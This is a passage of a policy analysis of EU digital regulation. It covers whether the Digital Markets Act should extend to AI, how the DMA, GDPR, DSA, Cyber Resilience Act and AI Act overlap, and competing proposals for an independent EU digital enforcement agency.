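Some people want to extend the list. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) argues that generative AI systems could become gateways to many other services, and proposes adding certain AI software to the list and treating some developers as gatekeepers. Open Future's *Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2025) accepts that the DMA already covers AI built into services such as search engines, but recommends adding foundation models so that regulators can deal with concentrated power in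 AI itself.

AmCham Poland (2025), a business group representing American companies, replies that the market is too competitive to need advance regulation. It counts more than 2,000 firms worldwide and warns that new rules could hold back European AI companies. That count is weak evidence about market power, because hundreds of firms can enter one part of the industry and still depend on the same supplier in another. Küsters and Kullas, in *Competition in GenAI*, report that efficient open-source models have spread dramatically since 2024, but that computing power is still the biggest bottleneck and Nvidia's dominance has grown.

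According to *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications*, markets are most likely to tip towards one company, and customers to become locked in, at the point where AI reaches users, particularly on phones. A company that controls the operating system can give its own assistant abilities that competitors can't match, however good their models are.

The Commission has chosen to work with the existing list. According to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission concluded in April 2026 that it was too early to amend the DMA, but it will apply the law to AI inside designated services and to AI products that fit an existing category, such as virtual assistants. Under its July decisions on Google, Android users will be able to call up a competing assistant by voice and have it book a taxi or suggest replies in a chat app. From January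 2027, Google must also share anonymised search data with other search providers, including AI chatbots with search functions, at a price set by a formula. The Commission is still discussing with Google how the ban on favouring its own services applies to AI-written answers in search.

De Streel's comment on the review supports leaving the DMA largely alone but doesn't mention AI. CERRE's report on AI agents is by Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer, so its conclusions are theirs. De Streel's 2021 article with Larouche still offers a useful way to think about the choice. A chatbot can be both a business that depends on Android and a newcomer that reduces people's need for Google Search, and the July decisions help it in both roles. But adding foundation models to the list could burden some of the companies most likely to unseat a gatekeeper, although the DMA's size thresholds would spare the smaller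 ones.

This approach works less well if an independent chatbot itself becomes a gateway. The Commission could try to designate it as a virtual assistant or a search engine. If neither category fits, the EU would have to amend the law, and by then the chatbot's position might be as hard to challenge as Google's is in search.

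## How would he reconcile the laws, and who should enforce them?

De Streel thinks EU legislators wrote the digital laws one at a time and left companies and regulators to work out how they fit together. He wants legislators to settle more of these questions themselves. In the long term, he would consider moving enforcement against the largest companies from the Commission to an independent agency.

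### Three kinds of overlap

In their June 2026 paper for CERRE, Zach Meyers and de Streel describe three ways two laws can overlap. The most serious is a contradiction, where a company can't obey one law without breaking the other. Contradictions are rare, because legislators usually catch them. In the second type, a company can obey both laws, but the laws have competing aims and neither includes guidance on how to balance them. In the third, both laws require much the same thing, but one is stricter. The legal answer is clear, because the company follows the stricter law, but the company may have to report the same facts twice or change its product from country to country.

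De Streel and Monti (2026), in *DMA Regulatory Interplays*, give an example of a national law that is stricter than the DMA. Germany's competition authority used the law to stop Meta from tying its virtual reality headsets to Facebook, a practice the DMA does not forbid. Meta appears to have made the change only in Germany, so users elsewhere did not benefit.

Meyers and de Streel concentrate on cases where laws have competing aims, because these are common and cause a lot of uncertainty. A company that can't tell how to balance those aims may drop a lawful product, or face two regulators who draw different conclusions from the same facts. Large global companies can pay lawyers to manage this more easily than small European ones can. Some companies may also cite one law as an excuse for doing less under another.

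### Opening up an app store

Suppose a games company wants to launch its own app store on a popular phone. If the maker of the phone's operating system is a gatekeeper, the DMA requires it to allow the new store. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, requires the gatekeeper to manage security risks, including those from outside software it must allow under the DMA. The DSA may require the new store to trace the traders who sell through it. But some users will download apps directly from websites, where no store checks the traders.

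The DMA lets gatekeepers protect security with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Monti and de Streel (2025), in *Interplay Between the DMA and Other Regulations*, explain how this could work. If security law requires a measure, such as a malware scan, the gatekeeper may apply it. If several measures would protect users equally well, the gatekeeper must choose the one that hinders competitors least. If it wants to do more than security law requires, such as having staff review every app, somebody has to weigh the extra security against the lost competition.

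The DMA doesn't specify how to weigh security against competition. Meyers and de Streel ask whether any loss of security overrides the DMA, or whether a large gain in competition can justify a small loss. Monti and de Streel concede that the exact duties of operating system providers are still unclear, so it may also be hard to tell which measures go further than the law requires.

They suggest guidance from the Commission, closer work with cybersecurity agencies, certification of app stores and quick dispute resolution. Independent certification looks best, because it takes the decision away from a company that may profit from keeping competitors out. Apple and its opponent Epic Games both gave support or input to the 2025 paper.

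### Is personal data a right or an asset?

The GDPR treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The DMA also treats data as something that competitors need, and Monti and de Streel argue that EU law has never properly reconciled the two views. For example, the GDPR lets people obtain their data in a usable format, while the DMA makes gatekeepers provide it continuously, in real time and for free. Monti and de Streel say that a start-up that receives the data is legally responsible for it. A gatekeeper that fears misuse may warn users, but in their view it should refuse a transfer only if a national authority has found that the recipient is breaking the GDPR.

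The same disagreement affects the choice Meta gives users between consenting to personalised advertising and paying. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said personal data is not a tradeable commodity. It also advised large platforms to offer a free version that uses less data, alongside the paid version and the fully personalised one. De Streel and Monti reply that users who choose how much data to give up for a service are trading it, which seems right.

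They argue less convincingly that the DMA's limits on combining data should not apply if the combination doesn't make markets less contestable. Their example is a gatekeeper that combines data to identify dangerous users. An exception is sensible in that case, and the gatekeeper would have to prove that it qualifies. But the exception would bring back some of the case-by-case disputes about effects that legislators wrote the DMA to avoid.

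The Commission and the Board published draft joint guidelines on the two laws in October 2025. De Streel and Monti welcome them but complain that some of the suggestions, such as regularly reminding users that they can move their data, have uncertain legal force. The draft doesn't specify whether a company that follows the suggestions complies with the law, or whether one that ignores them breaks it.

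Neither paper works out an overlap between the AI Act and another law in similar detail, which is a large gap. The June CERRE paper mentions the Act mainly as a law to enforce. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, point out that TikTok's recommendation system must satisfy the AI Act, the DSA, the GDPR and the EU's audiovisual law at once. Recruitment software would be another good test. The AI Act requires its provider to check data quality, which may take more personal information than the GDPR's rule on collecting as little as possible would normally allow.

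### Settling the tensions in law

Joint guidelines are quick to produce, but they don't bind the courts. Legislators can also remove duplicate rules. De Streel and Monti think the Commission may be right to propose repealing an older law on how platforms treat business users, because the DMA already covers gatekeepers and the older law burdened small platforms too. The Commission is also carrying out a "digital fitness check" of how all the laws work together. Meyers and de Streel note that the Commission has reasons to be lenient when it reviews laws it proposed, so they suggest that the European Court of Auditors or a stronger Regulatory Scrutiny Board carry out such reviews regularly.

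Meyers and de Streel would rather prevent conflicts between laws. Some laws already state which law prevails in a conflict, but they rarely define what counts as a conflict. Meyers and de Streel want legislators to use consistent definitions, and want the Commission to withdraw a proposal if amendments create tensions that nobody has resolved. They also suggest a prize for members of the European Parliament who do most for innovation, though this seems unlikely to change many votes.

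### Who enforces the AI Act now?

Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that national authorities enforce most of the Act. Each country must have a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market and can demand documents and impose fines. Each country must also have a notifying authority, which appoints the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. Governments had until August 2025 to choose these authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries.

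The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*, a 2026 policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission also asked for power over AI built into the largest platforms and search engines, and over systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The final law expanded the AI Office's role.

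### Too many regulators, and a political one at the top

Meyers and de Streel see two faults in the wider system. According to the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, more than 270 national and EU authorities deal with the digital sector. EU networks connect authorities that do the same job in different countries, but cooperation between different kinds of regulators, such as competition and privacy regulators, is much less developed.

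De Streel and Monti describe a recent case in which the Italian competition authority investigated Meta for building its own AI assistant into WhatsApp and shutting competing chatbots out of the business version. The Commission then opened a case covering every EU market except Italy. Italy adopted interim measures and the Commission considered its own, so the two had to coordinate a remedy that one authority could have designed alone. The EU's rule against punishing a company twice is of limited help, because it applies only when the second authority pursues the same facts, and the Court of Justice allows exceptions.

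The other fault is that the Commission is both an enforcer and a political body. EU law often requires national regulators to be independent of companies and politicians, but it doesn't require the same of the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament, bargains with national governments and negotiates with foreign powers. Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, said in 2022 that the Commission could not enforce data protection law because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to do so.

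It is harder to show that politics has changed any decision. Bruegel finds no evidence yet that the Commission has enforced the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act wrongly, though outsiders can rarely tell when it should have opened a case and didn't. Zenner and Koomen say that the Commission delayed its decisions on Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally delayed a Google Search fine in early 2026. The Commission later fined all three companies, so this is better evidence that it delayed than that it gave in, though delay alone can greatly benefit a gatekeeper.

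### Better cooperation

The most modest option is to help existing regulators work together. Meyers and de Streel would let them share confidential information and might require them to consult each other before opening a case.

Meyers and de Streel would also extend the work of the DMA High-Level Group to all the digital laws. The group brings together the EU networks for competition, consumer protection, privacy, telecoms and media. It can advise on keeping the DMA consistent with other laws and on investigations into new services, according to the European Commission (2025). It already has a subgroup on AI, but it can't handle individual cases, has no cybersecurity agencies among its members and works with little transparency. Meyers and de Streel would fix these problems too.

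Another possibility is the Digital Clearing House 2.0, a broader forum that would identify where regulators need joint guidance or action. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, proposed it. De Streel and Monti worry that understaffed regulators already belong to too many networks, and that a privacy authority would design the forum around privacy. They would start from the assumption that good aims can conflict.

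### The European Digital Enforcement Agency

The more radical option is a European System of Digital Regulators, with an EU agency, the EU-DEA, above a digital regulator in each country. De Streel has been interested in a similar system for years. He wrote about the weakness of EU enforcement in *An Institutional Roadmap to Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws* (2021), a study that the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament helped to fund. When he and Monti published *Improving EU Institutional Design to Better Supervise Digital Platforms* in January 2022, he said it was "pragmatic" to start with the Commission because a new authority would take time, but that a separate authority would be better in the long term.

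In one version of the plan, the EU-DEA would take over all the Commission's direct enforcement powers under the digital laws, including the AI Act. It would also take over the existing EU networks' powers over companies that operate across Europe. The 2025 version, by de Streel and Meyers, gave only the DMA and the DSA as examples.

Meyers and de Streel would build the agency by merging the EU bodies for telecoms regulators and DSA regulators. A small, full-time executive board would have extensive powers. National governments would appoint its members and the European Parliament would confirm them. The heads of the national regulators would form a second board and would have to act independently of their own authorities. Companies, their competitors and users would sit on an advisory committee. A company could challenge a decision before a board of appeal and then the Court of Justice.

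The model is banking supervision in the eurozone, where the European Central Bank supervises the significant banks through teams that include national officials. National digital regulators would similarly handle complaints, settle disputes, check that companies follow the agency's decisions and possibly supervise smaller firms. Meyers and de Streel admit that banking supervision habits still differ between countries.

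This plan suits the DSA better than the AI Act. The new national regulators would develop from today's telecoms and DSA authorities, but many high-risk AI systems are parts of medical devices or machines, which require different expertise. Meyers and de Streel don't say who would supervise those systems.

In their 2025 paper, they also considered splitting the Commission into three: a political executive, a regulator, and an agency to make national governments obey single market rules. This would deal with another conflict of interest, since the Commission may hesitate to take a government to court while it needs that government's vote on a new law. A milder version would separate the teams but keep them inside the Commission. The full split would be very difficult if it included competition cases, because moving those out of the Commission would, according to Bruegel, require every EU country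 to agree to change the Treaty.

### Would the Treaties allow it?

Meyers and de Streel think the EU could create the agency without changing its Treaties. The main obstacle is *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment in which the Court of Justice ruled that EU institutions may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not broad political choices. The Court was more flexible in 2014, when it rejected a UK challenge to the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) in emergencies. It upheld the power because the law set conditions for using it and judges could review the result.

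In the *Banco Popular* judgment of 2024, the Court said the test is whether a power is broadly discretionary or "precisely delineated". Meyers and de Streel count this as support, but the case also shows the limits on an agency's power. An EU agency drew up the plan for the failing Spanish bank, and the plan took effect only after the Commission endorsed it. Zenner and Koomen cite a legal commentary that calls the judgment a "revival" of *Meroni*.

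Much of the AI Office's work would probably pass this test. An agency could check whether a provider has documented its model, published a summary of its training data or notified the Commission after the model's training exceeded 10^25 computing operations. It could also demand information, test models and set fines under clear criteria.

Other decisions involve much more judgment. Bruegel counts designations, such as adding a model to the systemic-risk category because of its capabilities, among the Commission's most discretionary powers. Deciding whether a provider has reduced its model's risks enough also requires judgment, since the Act sets no numerical threshold for it. The Commission could keep the power to designate models and set detailed criteria for risk reduction, leaving the agency to apply them.

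That solution is in tension with de Streel's other ideas, because principles-based laws give regulators more discretion, which makes their powers harder to delegate. The agency would also have to balance competing aims that legislators left unresolved, and those are often political choices. Meyers and de Streel recognise the danger and say that high-level trade-offs should stay with politicians, but they don't specify which trade-offs count as high-level. The more clearly legislators settle these conflicts first, the better the agency would withstand legal challenges.

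### Bruegel's narrower agency

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why independence might help against American pressure. Suppose the EU gains B by enforcing its rules and a trade war would cost it D, which is larger than B. If the United States is certain to retaliate, enforcement leaves the EU with B − D, a loss, so the Commission does better by giving in. If an independent agency will enforce the rules whatever happens, retaliation only adds to America's own losses. But the United States could still press the EU to change the law or the agency's budget. Bruegel itself mentions that Washington threatened Britain in January 2026 over an investigation of X by Ofcom, an independent regulator.

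Even so, Bruegel would create an agency only for the DSA, which faces the strongest political pressure because it affects speech. It estimates that 200 to 250 staff could supervise the 21 platforms and search engines then covered, and that the agency would take three or four years to set up. Bruegel would leave the DMA with the Commission, whose competition officials work on many of the same cases.

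Bruegel's objection to including the AI Act is mostly about timing. The Act resembles product safety law, so the *Meroni* risk is lower than for the DMA. But legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late, and the Commission proposed changes before the whole Act applied. Bruegel wants the AI experts to stay close to the people who draft the law until it is more stable. This is a good reason to wait, though AI may never stop changing for long. A DSA agency would also add another regulator to a system that de Streel already thinks has too many.

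### Converting an existing agency

Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, and the technology analyst Maria Koomen propose that the EU start with a cooperation forum. During its 2028–2034 budget, it would turn HaDEA, an agency that manages health and digital spending programmes, into an enforcement agency for the DMA, the DSA, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and some cross-border data cases. Treaty reform would come last. They reply to Bruegel that, by then, the EU will have had two years' experience of the relevant AI Act rules.

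Their agency would have 450 to 500 staff, including about 140 for general-purpose models and data, and would rely partly on fees from the companies it supervises. The Commission would still decide which companies and models fall under the strictest rules. Keeping those decisions with the Commission makes their plan legally safer than transferring all its powers to the agency.

They say converting HaDEA would require no new agency and no standalone legislative proposal. But they admit that HaDEA can't legally enforce rules against companies without a new founding act, and that legislators would have to amend each digital law. Since most of the enforcement staff would come from the Commission, HaDEA would mainly contribute its offices and administration.

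Zenner and Koomen also note that CERRE's members include several companies that the agency it proposes would supervise. They argue elsewhere in the paper that large technology firms may prefer a predictable regulator to a political one, so those companies might welcome the agency.

### The official response

Ministers from 13 EU countries discussed a single digital regulator in October 2025, according to Bruegel. But Bertuzzi, in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, reports that Brussels and national governments have been reluctant to give up powers, and that governments don't want to pay for a costly new body. Zenner and Koomen add that the Commission supports centralisation when it would gain powers and resists it when it would lose them. The Greens/EFA group openly supports an agency.

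The AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act.
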